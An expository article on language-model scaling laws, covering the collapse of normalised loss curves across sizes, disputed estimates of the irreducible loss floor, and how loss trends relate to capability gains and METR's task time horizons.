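Here x is the fraction of training completed, and the floor comes from a scaling law fitted to the same series. Suppose the floor is 2.0. If a small model's loss is 3.2 halfway through training and 3.0 at the end, its normalised loss at halfway is (3.2 − 2.0)/(3.0 − 2.0) = 1.2. If a larger model's loss goes from 2.6 to 2.5 over the same half of training, its normalised loss at halfway is (2.6 − 2.0)/(2.5 − 2.0), also 1.2. The two models lie on the same normalised curve despite their different losses.

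With a constant learning rate, the normalised loss curves of models of different sizes differed by about as much as repeated runs of one model with different seeds. The curves agreed more closely when the learning rate fell to zero. For up to the last half of training, the spread across sizes was then smaller than the relative spread in excess loss between repeated runs of one model. Qiu and colleagues call this supercollapse.

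The curves can differ by less than the noise level because each run is divided by its own final excess loss. If an unlucky run has an excess loss 2 per cent too high at both the halfway point and the end, the error cancels. Only noise that arises between the two points remains, and a falling learning rate reduces it. In the researchers' model of SGD, the squared spread near the end of training is proportional to the current learning rate times the fraction of training left, where training is measured by the sum of the learning rates so far. The measured spread followed this rule under many schedules. Dividing by the average final loss over several runs instead would bring the spread back up to the noise level. Supercollapse therefore depends partly on the choice of normalisation, and does not mean that researchers can predict a model's actual loss more precisely than its random variation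 allows.

### Why the curves coincide

With a constant learning rate, collapse follows from an ordinary scaling law. Suppose the excess loss of a model with p parameters after t tokens is t^(−μ) + p^(−ν), in suitable units. The first term comes from limited training and the second from limited size. For a fixed compute budget, proportional to p times t, the loss is lowest when:

μ·t^(−μ) = ν·p^(−ν)

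At the end of compute-optimal training, the first term is therefore always r = ν/μ times the second. Dividing the curve by its final value cancels the model size and leaves:

normalised loss at x = (r·x^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1)

If both exponents are 0.3, for example, r is 1, and every model has a normalised loss of about 1.12 halfway through training. The cancellation also holds if every model trains for the same multiple of its optimal length, such as twice or half, because the ratio of the two terms still does not depend on size. Qiu and colleagues prove a partial converse. If smooth loss curves collapse exactly, the best excess loss at each compute budget must follow a power law.

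Most developers lower the learning rate during training, which bends the curves away from this formula. SGD estimates the slope of the loss from a small batch of examples, and the resulting noise raises the loss. Qiu and colleagues approximate the effect as:

loss ≈ loss without noise + ¼ × learning rate × variance of the estimated slope

They used a version of this formula to predict the curves for other schedules from runs with a constant learning rate. On the image task, a single fitted coefficient of 0.21 in place of ¼ worked well across schedules, model sizes and training lengths. The variance divided by the excess loss also followed nearly the same path at every size, so noise multiplies the excess loss by about the same factor in small and large models, and a new schedule changes the shape of all their curves in the same way.

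Collapse is thus weaker evidence for a limiting network than it may appear. Any series of models with the right two-term loss would show it at a constant learning rate, whether or not the networks had a common limit. The regularity in the noise adds some evidence, because the scaling law does not imply it. It suggests that some statistics of training depend on the fraction of training completed and hardly at all on model size. When training is measured as a fraction of the total, the loss curves also no longer show the drift between widths that Vyas and colleagues found late in training.

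### Larger models and other measures

*Universal scaling law*, a November 2026 paper from Meta, extends collapse to much larger models and to measures other than loss. Bu and colleagues trained language models of up to 7 billion parameters using a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the weights are used for each token. They also trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on text and images together.

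Bu and colleagues combine a scaling law, which predicts a run's final loss, with the shared normalised curve, which gives the relative loss at each earlier point. Models compared at 30 per cent of training should therefore have the same compute exponent as models compared at the end. Bu and colleagues also ignore a short initial period and choose the offset that makes the curves agree best, instead of subtracting the estimated floor. Using models of 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters, they predicted the loss curve of the 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5 per cent throughout. The average error was 0.16 per cent, compared with 1.06 per cent under Qiu and colleagues' normalisation.

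Another test used Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active for each token. Bu and colleagues took the curve from smaller models in the series and the first 3 of the large run's 95 checkpoints (saved states), and combined it with Microsoft's scaling law. The resulting curve extended about 130-fold in compute and differed from the loss at the remaining checkpoints by 0.34 per cent on average and 0.68 per cent at most.

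This is impressive, but the exercise was retrospective, and expressing the error as a percentage of the total loss makes it look smaller. By a standard estimate, the run used about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, for which Microsoft's formula gives a final loss of about 0.80. Only 0.11 of that lies above the floor, so the final error of up to 0.3 per cent of the total loss is up to about 2 per cent of the loss above the floor.

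Bu and colleagues also found collapse in benchmark results on LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning. For HellaSwag, they first converted accuracy to the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 90 per cent becomes about 2.2. The models trained on text and images showed the same pattern on multiple-choice questions, factual questions and measures of image quality. Some measures of ability can therefore follow a shared curve during training, at least on tasks where these models improve gradually.

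Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ABRA*, found loss-curve collapse in image generators from Luma AI. These are diffusion transformers, which learn to turn random noise into a picture that matches a description. The models ranged from 60 million to 2 billion parameters, and both width and depth increased with size. At 200 image tokens per parameter, the rescaled curves of six models had a common shape. The researchers ran four seeds for each of the three smallest models, up to 250 million parameters. After the first 15 per cent of training, the differences between these three sizes were no larger than those between seeds. The researchers did not make this comparison for the larger models, and they had to smooth the raw losses because of noise.

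Loss curves still collapse when every model trains for the same multiple of the compute-optimal length. Bu and colleagues observed this in different series at 20, 100 and 625 tokens per parameter. The collapse therefore doesn't justify Chickering and colleagues' inference that their models trained at or near the compute-optimal length.

### A fixed curve from changing networks

A normalised curve can stay the same while the quantity it describes keeps changing. Suppose a colony of bacteria doubles every hour. A plot of its population over the last ten hours, divided by the final population, looks the same no matter which hour it ends on, even though the colony is not approaching a fixed size.

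For transformers, normalisation removes the differences in final loss that appear as models grow. The remaining curve also shows average loss, so two models that share it could still give different probabilities to most words in a text. Similarly, Bu and colleagues found that the overall size of a model's weights followed a shared curve during training once they subtracted its starting value and divided by its total change. The unscaled final values still varied with model size, approximately as a power law.

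Collapse does not identify a particular limit either. The theorems on width and depth show that different learning-rate rules lead to different limits. Qiu and colleagues used µP, while Bu and colleagues reduced the learning rate in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of training steps. They also analysed DataDecide, a public collection of models in which the effective learning rate fell as 1/T. The loss curves collapsed under all three rules.

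There is therefore good evidence of a joint limit only for normalised training curves. These experiments did not test whether the networks' outputs also have a joint limit, which would be a much stronger result.

### When collapse fails

Collapse requires developers to scale several settings together. Qiu and colleagues deliberately broke it in several ways, and also tried adding layers.

| Change | Task | Effect on normalised curves |
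|---|---|---|
| Same learning rate at every width, in place of µP | Artificial function | Curves separate |
| Tokens grow as parameters^1.2 instead of parameters^1.02 | Chess | Larger models' curves shift down |
| Offset far from the fitted floor | Images | Curves separate |
| Depth grows instead of width | Chess | Mostly collapse, with a small shift |

The researchers could not tell whether the shift with depth came from the small size of the models. With the wrong learning rate, the curves separated even among small networks whose final losses were almost identical. In simulated curves, a slightly wrong ratio of data to parameters also clearly disrupted the collapse, though it hardly worsened the scaling law. When curves fail to collapse, then, the developer may be scaling the settings badly, but the failure does not by itself mean that the loss will stop falling.

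Bu and colleagues also require that the number of tokens per parameter, the optimiser and the shape of the learning-rate schedule stay the same across sizes. The product of learning rate, weight decay and number of steps must stay the same too. This product determines how much of the training run the final weights reflect. The learning rate does not have to be optimal, as long as it scales correctly. For mixture-of-experts models, they also recommend keeping the number of experts fixed. Moderate changes in the ratio of width to depth did little harm.

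They also advise using models of at least 2 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, or 1 billion at 100. The loss curves of smaller models can also collapse, but less exactly. In one DataDecide series, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, predictions on 11 sets of text were off by 0.3 to 1.3 per cent on average and by as much as 7 per cent at individual checkpoints.

These conditions hold within a planned series of models, but often not between a company's successive products. If a developer changes the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule or the amount of data per parameter, the new models may follow a different curve, which forecasters would have to fit separately.

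## Whether the loss has a floor, and where it lies

Qiu and colleagues had to subtract an estimated loss floor to line up the loss curves of different models, and the curves separated when the estimate was far off. The floor also determines how much further the loss could fall with larger models. Theory implies that the floor exists and is above zero, but estimates of it from the same set of models differ by more than a tenth of a nat.

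### Why there should be a floor

The floor is the entropy of the text, which is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. If every 1,000-token page of a corpus contained a random ten-digit code, a perfect predictor would have a loss of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, on each digit. The code would add 23 nats per page, raising the floor by 0.023 nats per token. Most unpredictability in real text is less obvious, such as a writer's choice among several suitable words.

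A power law without a floor must therefore fail at some scale, since it eventually gives a loss below the entropy.

### The fits of 2020, 2022 and 2024

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web pages. They fitted power laws with no floor:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

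L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

N is the number of non-embedding parameters, D is the number of tokens, and C is compute in petaflop-days (8.64 × 10^19 operations each). Each law applies when the other resources are not the bottleneck. The losses showed no sign of levelling off, but Kaplan and colleagues noted that the losses must eventually do so because language has non-zero entropy.

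Kaplan and colleagues also calculated where their laws would contradict each other. According to their fits, most additional compute should go into larger models, so data should grow only 1.8 times when compute grows tenfold. With so little extra data, the loss can't fall as fast under the data law as the compute law predicts. The two laws cross at about 10,000 petaflop-days, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. They conjectured that this loss was a rough estimate of the entropy of language, but warned that the numbers could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

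Developers have since passed this amount of compute. Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, for example, used about 28 times as much. The contradiction also depended on data growing slowly relative to compute. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times the data. At that rate, the loss predicted by Kaplan and colleagues' data law falls as C^(−0.048), almost in parallel with their compute law, and the two do not cross at any realistic scale. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) summarises later studies that trace most of the disagreement about data to learning-rate schedules, batch sizes and the way Kaplan and colleagues counted compute.

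Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted the loss as E + A·N^(−a) + B·D^(−b), where N is model size and D is the amount of training data. They estimated the floor, E, at 1.69 nats per token and interpreted it as the entropy of natural text.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked this fit by recovering 245 of the data points from a published chart, where each point's colour showed its loss to within about 0.01. They left out five outliers with very little data for their size. The table compares the two sets of constants and the losses they imply for two models. The larger model is Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their advice.

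| Quantity | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| Exponent for parameters, a | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| Exponent for data, b | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| Loss with 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 2.53 | 2.53 | |
| Loss with 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.92 | 1.97 | |

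The floors differ by about four standard errors, mainly because Hoffmann and colleagues made a mistake in the original fitting procedure, which they have confirmed. They averaged the errors over all the models instead of summing them, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped before it reached the best fit. The mistake also made their confidence intervals far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs. The original paper also rounded the data exponent to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens.

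The refit has its own uncertainty. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five outliers back, their estimate of the floor rose to 1.89, with a standard error of 0.044. Five points out of 245 moved the estimate by more than two of the original standard errors. Those standard errors also don't account for the possibility that the formula is wrong and the true curve has another shape.

The advice on dividing compute between model size and data has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds it robust to various changes in the analysis. The floor is the same however the compute is divided, so it cancels out of the calculation, and a scaling law can be a good guide to training even if it estimates the floor poorly.

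### How weakly the data fix the floor

Two curves with different floors can look almost the same over a wide range of compute. Compare these two, where C is compute in units of the smallest training run:

Curve 1: 1.7 + 1.3·C^(−0.15)

Curve 2: 1.5 + 1.5·C^(−0.1186)

| Compute, C | Curve 1 | Curve 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| 32 | 2.47 | 2.49 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 2.16 | 2.16 | 0.00 |
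| 10 million | 1.82 | 1.72 | 0.09 |
| Infinite | 1.70 | 1.50 | 0.20 |

Between C = 1 and C = 1,000, the curves never differ by more than about 0.022 nats. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that changing the random seed alone moved the loss by roughly 0.02. A developer with a few runs in this range could easily choose the wrong curve, although many repeated runs would help tell the curves apart.

The error looks larger when measured in compute. Curve 1 reaches a loss of 1.82 at about C = 10 million, whereas Curve 2 reaches it with about a twentieth of that compute.

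Real data leave similar room for error. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) used the standard method to fit the same five-constant law to four published sets of language-model runs. They then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well, and extrapolated to 300 times the largest training compute. The most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Part of this spread came from poor optimisation, since the standard method had missed the best fit by 2 to 180 per cent of the fitting error. But better optimisation does not always remove the ambiguity. On artificial data, two curves with fitting errors within 1 per cent of the best possible still differed 75-fold in the compute required.

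### Three different floors

Researchers use "floor" for at least three quantities:

- The **text floor** is the entropy of the text.
- The **architecture floor** is the loss that a given type of network approaches as model size, data and training all grow without limit.
- The **dataset floor** is the lowest loss that a given training method can reach on new text when the training data are fixed but compute is unlimited.

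The text floor depends on the corpus. Deleting the random codes in the earlier example would lower the floor by about 0.023 nats per token without improving any model. A corpus with more computer code or legal boilerplate could also have a lower floor, if such text is more predictable.

Changing the tokeniser also changes the floor, because the same total loss is averaged over a different number of tokens. If a perfect predictor's total loss on a page is 900 nats, the floor is 1.8 nats per token when the tokeniser splits the page into 500 tokens, and 2.25 when it splits it into 400. Kaplan and colleagues therefore expected a change of tokeniser to multiply all losses by a common factor. Measuring loss per character avoids this problem. Their text had about 4.3 characters per token, so their conjectured entropy of 1.7 nats per token is about 0.40 nats per character.

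One cannot directly compare the floors of different projects. Microsoft's formula for the MAI-Base-2 series has a floor of about 0.69 nats, well below the 1.69 nats of Hoffmann and colleagues. The two groups used different text and different tokens, so the lower floor does not mean that Microsoft's models can predict better than a perfect predictor.

The architecture floor could be higher than the text floor, partly because context is limited. The models of Kaplan and colleagues read at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so a name that last appeared 2,000 tokens earlier would be hard for them to predict at any size. Kaplan and colleagues also compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. LSTMs did as well as transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but worse on later ones. A network that makes poor use of distant text may therefore level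 off at a higher loss.

Loss curves from a single architecture cannot separate the entropy of the text from the architecture's own floor. Hoffmann and colleagues split the loss into the entropy of the text (E), the gap between a perfect predictor and the best transformer of size N, and the loss added by finite data and training. They assume the gap shrinks to zero as N grows, following A·N^(−a). If it shrank to 0.05 instead, the fit would add 0.05 to E. The fitted E therefore estimates the architecture floor, which may be higher than the entropy.

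### Estimating the floor of a fixed dataset

The dataset floor is easier to approach, because researchers can keep the dataset small and spend far more compute than usual. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) did this with 200 million tokens of web text in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They first used a standard recipe, making the model larger and repeating the data, but the models eventually overfitted and their loss on new text rose. They then tried recipes whose loss kept falling, and estimated the loss at which each would level off.

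| Recipe | What goes to infinity | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing, because of overfitting | 3.75 (best after tuning) |
| Stronger weight decay, retuned at each size | Model size | 3.43 |
| Averaging separately trained models of 300 million parameters | Number of models | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings chosen for large groups of models | Number of models | 3.27 |
| Averaging ever more models of ever larger size | Both | 3.17 |

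With stronger weight decay, up to 30 times the usual amount, the loss followed this law, in which N is in billions of parameters:

L(N) = 3.43 + 0.05·N^(−1.02)

This fit estimates three constants from only four model sizes, but the estimate of 3.43 is fairly secure because the loss of the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, was already within about 0.04 of it. Repeating the analysis with three random seeds moved the estimated floors by at most 0.02.

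The floor of 3.43 depends on the training recipe as well as the data. An average of three models with 300 million parameters each had a lower loss. Kim and colleagues also generated text with an average of eight such models, then trained a new model of the same size on that text and the original data. Its loss was 3.36, below their estimate for an infinitely large model trained directly on the original data.

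Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, then fitted another law for how each recipe's best loss changes with the amount of data. For the standard, weight-decay and combined recipes, the exponents were between 0.23 and 0.24, and the floors between 1.89 and 1.96. They point out that the floors should be equal if every recipe approaches perfect prediction with unlimited data and compute. In that case, a better recipe would save the same proportion of data at every scale. At 200 million tokens, they estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match the combined one.

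The near-equal floors are weak evidence for a common endpoint. With an exponent of about 0.235, the eightfold increase in data removes only about 39 per cent of the excess loss, so most of the distance to the floor is extrapolated from four dataset sizes. For the combined recipe, the four points are themselves extrapolated, first in the number of models and then in their size. A bias shared by all three fits could also produce similar floors. The gaps between the recipes at 200 million tokens are better established, because Kim and colleagues measured most of the improvement directly.

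### Laws that bend

All these estimates assume that the excess loss follows a single power law in each resource. But models may learn some types of text much faster than others. Zhao and Ren analyse this case and find that the types models learn quickly stop contributing to the improvement early, while slower types determine the loss at large scale. The exponent then drifts as models grow.

A component of the loss that falls slowly can also be mistaken for part of the floor. For example, the term 0.3·C^(−0.05) falls by only 29 per cent over a thousandfold increase in compute. A researcher who fits a single power law might treat most of this term as irreducible, although enough compute would remove it.

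Caballero and colleagues proposed broken neural scaling laws, which allow for such changes by smoothly joining several power laws. Each break adds three constants, which set where the slope changes, by how much and how abruptly. These curves can fit almost any loss data, including losses that rise and then fall. But a fit cannot locate a break at a scale that nobody has reached, so the added flexibility does little to help predict a future change in the trend.

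Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, propose a law for models that see the same data repeatedly:

L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h)

h = a·N^(−α) + b·T^(−β) + c·N^γ·D^(−δ)

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, T is the number of tokens processed including repeats, and D is the number of distinct tokens. The three terms in h represent the effects of too small a model, too little training, and overfitting. With D fixed, the overfitting term grows with model size, so the loss is lowest at a finite size and remains above E. The loss approaches E only if the data grow fast enough for the overfitting term to vanish.

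This law is the best tested of the 2026 proposals. Bryant and Liu fitted it to four sets of their own experiments and five published sets of language-model runs, each time holding out the roughly 10% of runs with the most compute or the most data. It had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 tests, against rivals including Hoffmann and colleagues' formula and a broken law with two breaks. The extrapolations were fairly short, though, and did not test the value of E.

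The law also conflicts with the results of Kim and colleagues. It implies that, on a fixed dataset, a large enough model does no better than one that has learned nothing, but their models kept improving with size once they retuned the weight decay. The two can be reconciled because Bryant and Liu say that each fit applies to one training recipe. The loss may then rise because the weight decay is too weak for large models, rather than because of a limit set by the data.

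Zhao and Ren propose a sum of three power laws in model size. Fitting several power laws to a narrow range of sizes is unreliable, because curves with similar exponents look nearly the same there. To get a stable starting point for the fit, they take the differences between the losses of successive models, which cancels the floor. For example, three models, each ten times larger than the last, might have losses of 3.0, 2.6 and 2.4. The improvements are 0.4 and 0.2. If each further improvement is half the previous one, the remaining improvements add up to 0.2 and the floor is 2.2. But if noise had raised the last loss by 0.02, to 2.42, the ratio between improvements would be 0.45 instead of 0.5, and the estimated floor would rise by 0.07, to 2.27.

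The evidence for their method is weaker. On Pythia, a public series of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the method's average error on held-out models was 5.9 per cent, and 10.2 per cent for versions trained on text with duplicates removed.

Lower error inside the fitted range does not guarantee better extrapolation. *Skaling* (2026) compares a new law with that of Hoffmann and colleagues on Farseer, a large public collection of training runs. With the full collection, the new law had an error of 0.41 inside the fitted range, compared with 0.77 for the older law, but far outside the range the errors were almost the same, at 2.32 and 2.46. With a smaller selection of runs, the new law's error far outside the range was much lower, at 1.57 compared with 9.82.

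### Whether a new architecture changes the exponent

A better architecture can reduce the excess loss by a constant factor or make it fall faster as models grow. If the excess loss falls with compute as C^(−0.1), an architecture that cuts it by 20 per cent at every scale needs about a tenth of the compute to reach any given loss. Changing the exponent to −0.11 instead gives a benefit that grows with scale, lowering the excess loss by 7 per cent after a thousandfold increase in compute and by 13 per cent after a millionfold one.

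Most known changes seem to affect only the constants. Kaplan and colleagues found that a transformer's shape hardly mattered at a given size. A network with 6 very wide layers had a loss within 3 per cent of one with 48 narrower layers. *Fast and Simplex* (Roy, Chou and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier studies in which changes to the architecture or optimiser left the exponent almost the same, while changes to the data could alter it. This agrees with the theories that trace the exponent to the structure of the data.

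Roy and colleagues present 2-simplicial attention as an exception. An ordinary attention head compares a query with one key at a time, while a 2-simplicial head compares it with pairs of keys, by multiplying matching components of the three vectors and summing the results. The head can then respond directly to a combination of two earlier tokens. Comparing every possible pair would take too much compute, so they limited the pairs to nearby tokens and used the new attention in every fourth layer.

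They trained mixture-of-experts models of three sizes with and without the new attention, using the same number of tokens. For each size, given as the number of parameters active per token, the table shows how much the new attention reduced the loss on the answers to four benchmarks. A negative number means the loss increased.

| Benchmark | 1 billion | 2 billion | 3.5 billion | Reported increase in exponent |
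|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −0.8% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 18.5% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | −0.2% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 8.5% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 0.0% | 0.7% | 2.2% | 20.2% |
| MBPP (short programs) | −0.9% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 6.8% |

If the exponent were higher, the advantage should keep growing with size, but on MMLU and MBPP it shrank slightly between the two larger models. With only three sizes and apparently one run of each, noise could explain much of the pattern.

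Roy and colleagues also left the floor out of their fits, assuming it was small. The slope of a loss curve on logarithmic axes equals the true exponent times the share of the loss above the floor. If that share is 50 per cent for one architecture and 55 per cent for another, the second curve is 10 per cent steeper even if the exponents are identical. A lower floor could therefore produce differences as large as those they report.

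Their models covered only a 3.5-fold range in active parameters. The two curves compared earlier were hard to tell apart over a thousandfold range of compute, even though their exponents, 0.15 and 0.1186, differ by more than any two in the table.

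## Whether capability gains have followed the trends

Loss curves describe how well models predict text, but most people who extrapolate AI progress want to know what models will be able to do. Models' abilities can keep rising even when the loss is close to its floor.

Suppose one token in 10,000 is a decision on which a long piece of work depends, such as which step of a proof to try next. If a model makes the right choice with 90 per cent probability, its loss on those tokens is 0.105 nats, compared with 0.010 nats at 99 per cent. This improvement lowers the average loss over all tokens by only about 0.00001 nats, far less than the 0.02 nats by which Kaplan and colleagues saw the loss vary between random seeds. But it raises the chance of getting 20 such decisions right in a row from 12 per cent to 82 per cent.

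### The arithmetic of long tasks

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) turns this into a general formula. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake. It then completes H steps with probability p^H, so the task length at which it succeeds with probability s is:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Reliability per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
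|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 per cent would barely change the score on a test of single steps, yet it lets a model manage tasks ten times as long. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the manageable length. Task length can therefore grow exponentially while accuracy per step rises from 99 to 99.5 to 99.75 per cent, which looks like diminishing returns on an ordinary benchmark.

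Under this formula, ability could also level off. If ambiguous instructions or faulty tools kept the error rate per step from falling below 0.1 per cent, no other improvement would raise the task length at which a model succeeds half the time above 693 steps.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tested only whether models could carry out steps correctly, by giving them the plan and the facts they needed. Larger models completed more steps, even when smaller ones were already perfect on a single step. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when the text they were reading contained their own earlier mistakes. Using a larger model did not fix this, but models trained to reason before answering largely avoided it. Models can also notice and repair errors, which can make them do better on long tasks than constant accuracy per step would predict.

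Real tasks also depart from the formula. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests models on software tasks that human experts have timed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an even chance of success, six attempts at a task would all end the same way only about 3 per cent of the time. Much of the variation therefore comes from differences between tasks rather than random slips during them.

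A second comparison supports the same conclusion. Under the formula, the task length at 80 per cent success is about a third of the length at 50 per cent. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that it was roughly a fifth, as one would expect if tasks of equal length differ a lot in difficulty.

### What a perfect predictor could do

A model whose loss equaled the entropy of text would be far more capable than the people who wrote the text. An author can multiply two large prime numbers and print the product followed by its factors. To predict the factors, a model has to factor the product, which is much harder than multiplying. Likewise, a scientist reporting a measurement only has to copy it down, while a good predictor has to estimate it from the preceding text. The predictor also has to do this for every writer, in every field and language. So if the lowest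 possible loss implies a limit on ability, that limit is very high.

Whether larger models get anywhere near it is another matter. The blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, set out the optimists' case in four steps:

1. More compute and data will keep lowering the loss.
2. The loss may fall all the way to the entropy of text.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in text would have a large share of all human abilities.
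4. Each feasible increase in scale makes models noticeably more capable.

nost accepted the first three steps and disputed the last. Most of the abilities people care about might lie in the final sliver of loss above the entropy, in a difference too small to measure. If a noticeable gain takes ten times the compute, the argument matters for forecasting, but if it takes 10^100 times the compute, the perfect predictor is irrelevant.

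In 2021, the evidence for capability gains was mainly that GPT-3 did better than GPT-2, and the blogger nostalgebraist doubted how much this showed. When prompted with a few worked examples, GPT-3 did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, a transformer 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. A prompt tests both whether the model can do the task and whether it can work out which task the writer has in mind. Larger models improve at both, so prompting can understate what a model can do and still overstate how much that ability improved with size.

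One reason to expect slow gains from plain web text is that models learn common patterns before rare ones, and forum slang and celebrity gossip are far more common online than research mathematics. A model might need to be enormous and train on a vast amount of text before the rare material affected its behaviour.

nost predicted that larger language models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and had stopped endorsing parts of the draft by the time it appeared. Models have since solved open mathematical problems, which goes well beyond what that prediction allowed. It does not show that size alone would have been enough, because developers also changed the data and the training.

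### Predicting tasks from the loss

Researchers have tried to predict ability from loss by fitting one to the other. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) found that loss predicts the average error over many tasks, but left predicting the error on individual tasks to later work. Averaging helps because irregularities partly cancel. If the error drops suddenly in small models on one task and in large models on another, the average falls more gradually than either.

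Performance on individual tasks is much less regular. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, a meta-analysis by Lourie, Hu and Cho, found that task performance, after a suitable transformation, closely fit a straight line in only 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could also alter the trend completely.

The review *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) lists the ways performance on a task can depart from a steady trend as models grow. It can stay flat and then jump, get worse, or get worse before it gets better. For example, a larger model might do worse when asked to end a famous proverb with an unusual word, because it has memorised the usual ending more firmly.

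The same review reports a more encouraging 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues. Models pretrained on the same data to equal loss had similar abilities, even when they differed in size, architecture, training settings or tokeniser. A developer who scales up a model on unchanged data can therefore learn something about its abilities from the loss, but the link between loss and ability may not hold for a new mixture of text.

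Sudden jumps in capability are the hardest to forecast, and the way researchers score a task can produce them. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, errors in each token are independent, and the answer counts as correct only if all ten are right.

| Accuracy per token | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If accuracy per token is p, the score is about p^10, which can stay near zero and then rise sharply even as p rises steadily with scale. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many reported jumps arise in this way. Taking the logarithm of the score removes the jump in this example, since the logarithm of p^10 is 10 times the logarithm of p. Bu and colleagues note that existing scaling laws for tasks often use the logarithm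 of the pass rate or accuracy, as OpenAI did when it predicted GPT-4's programming results.

According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, choosing the metric carefully reduces the irregularity in capability gains but does not eliminate it. In 2024, for instance, Du and colleagues found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, even under a smoother metric.

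Even with a smooth metric, practical performance is hard to forecast. A user needs the whole answer to be right, and converting accuracy per token into the share of fully correct answers magnifies small errors in the forecast. If a forecaster expects an accuracy per token of 90 per cent, give or take two points, the share of ten-token answers that are fully correct could be anywhere from 28 to 43 per cent.

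### What developers scale has changed

Strictly, a scaling law holds only for text from one fixed source, but people use "scaling" much more broadly. Developers first focused on adding parameters, then on adding data, and then on choosing better data. More recently they have turned to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, and to giving models more computation when they are used, so that they can write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

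Better data can change which abilities a model acquires at a given size. If a developer fills the training set with mathematics and code, the model learns these early instead of learning less useful material first. Better data is a large part of why some small models now outperform very large ones from a few years ago. Plain web text contains few examples of the work now wanted from models, such as proving new theorems or building whole programs, so developers pay experts to produce examples or have models generate them.

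Reinforcement learning has no public scaling law as widely accepted as those for pretraining. It has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is vaguely defined or slow to confirm.

Meta's Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters has 126 layers, while the more recent DeepSeek-V4 has 61 and Kimi K3 has 93. The newer models are more capable but have fewer layers, so this series does not match any of the infinite-depth limits that theorists study.

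Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names pretraining, reinforcement learning, computation at the time of use and agent scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and manages its work) as the four drivers of progress. All four have continued to work. A long trend in ability therefore reflects several methods in succession rather than the growth of one architecture. The trend could continue after pretraining stopped producing gains, or stall while the pretraining loss was still falling as predicted.

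### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend in ability is in METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task a model can complete. METR has skilled professionals attempt most of its software tasks and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as a task's length. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve to the chance of success at each length. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50 per cent chance of success.

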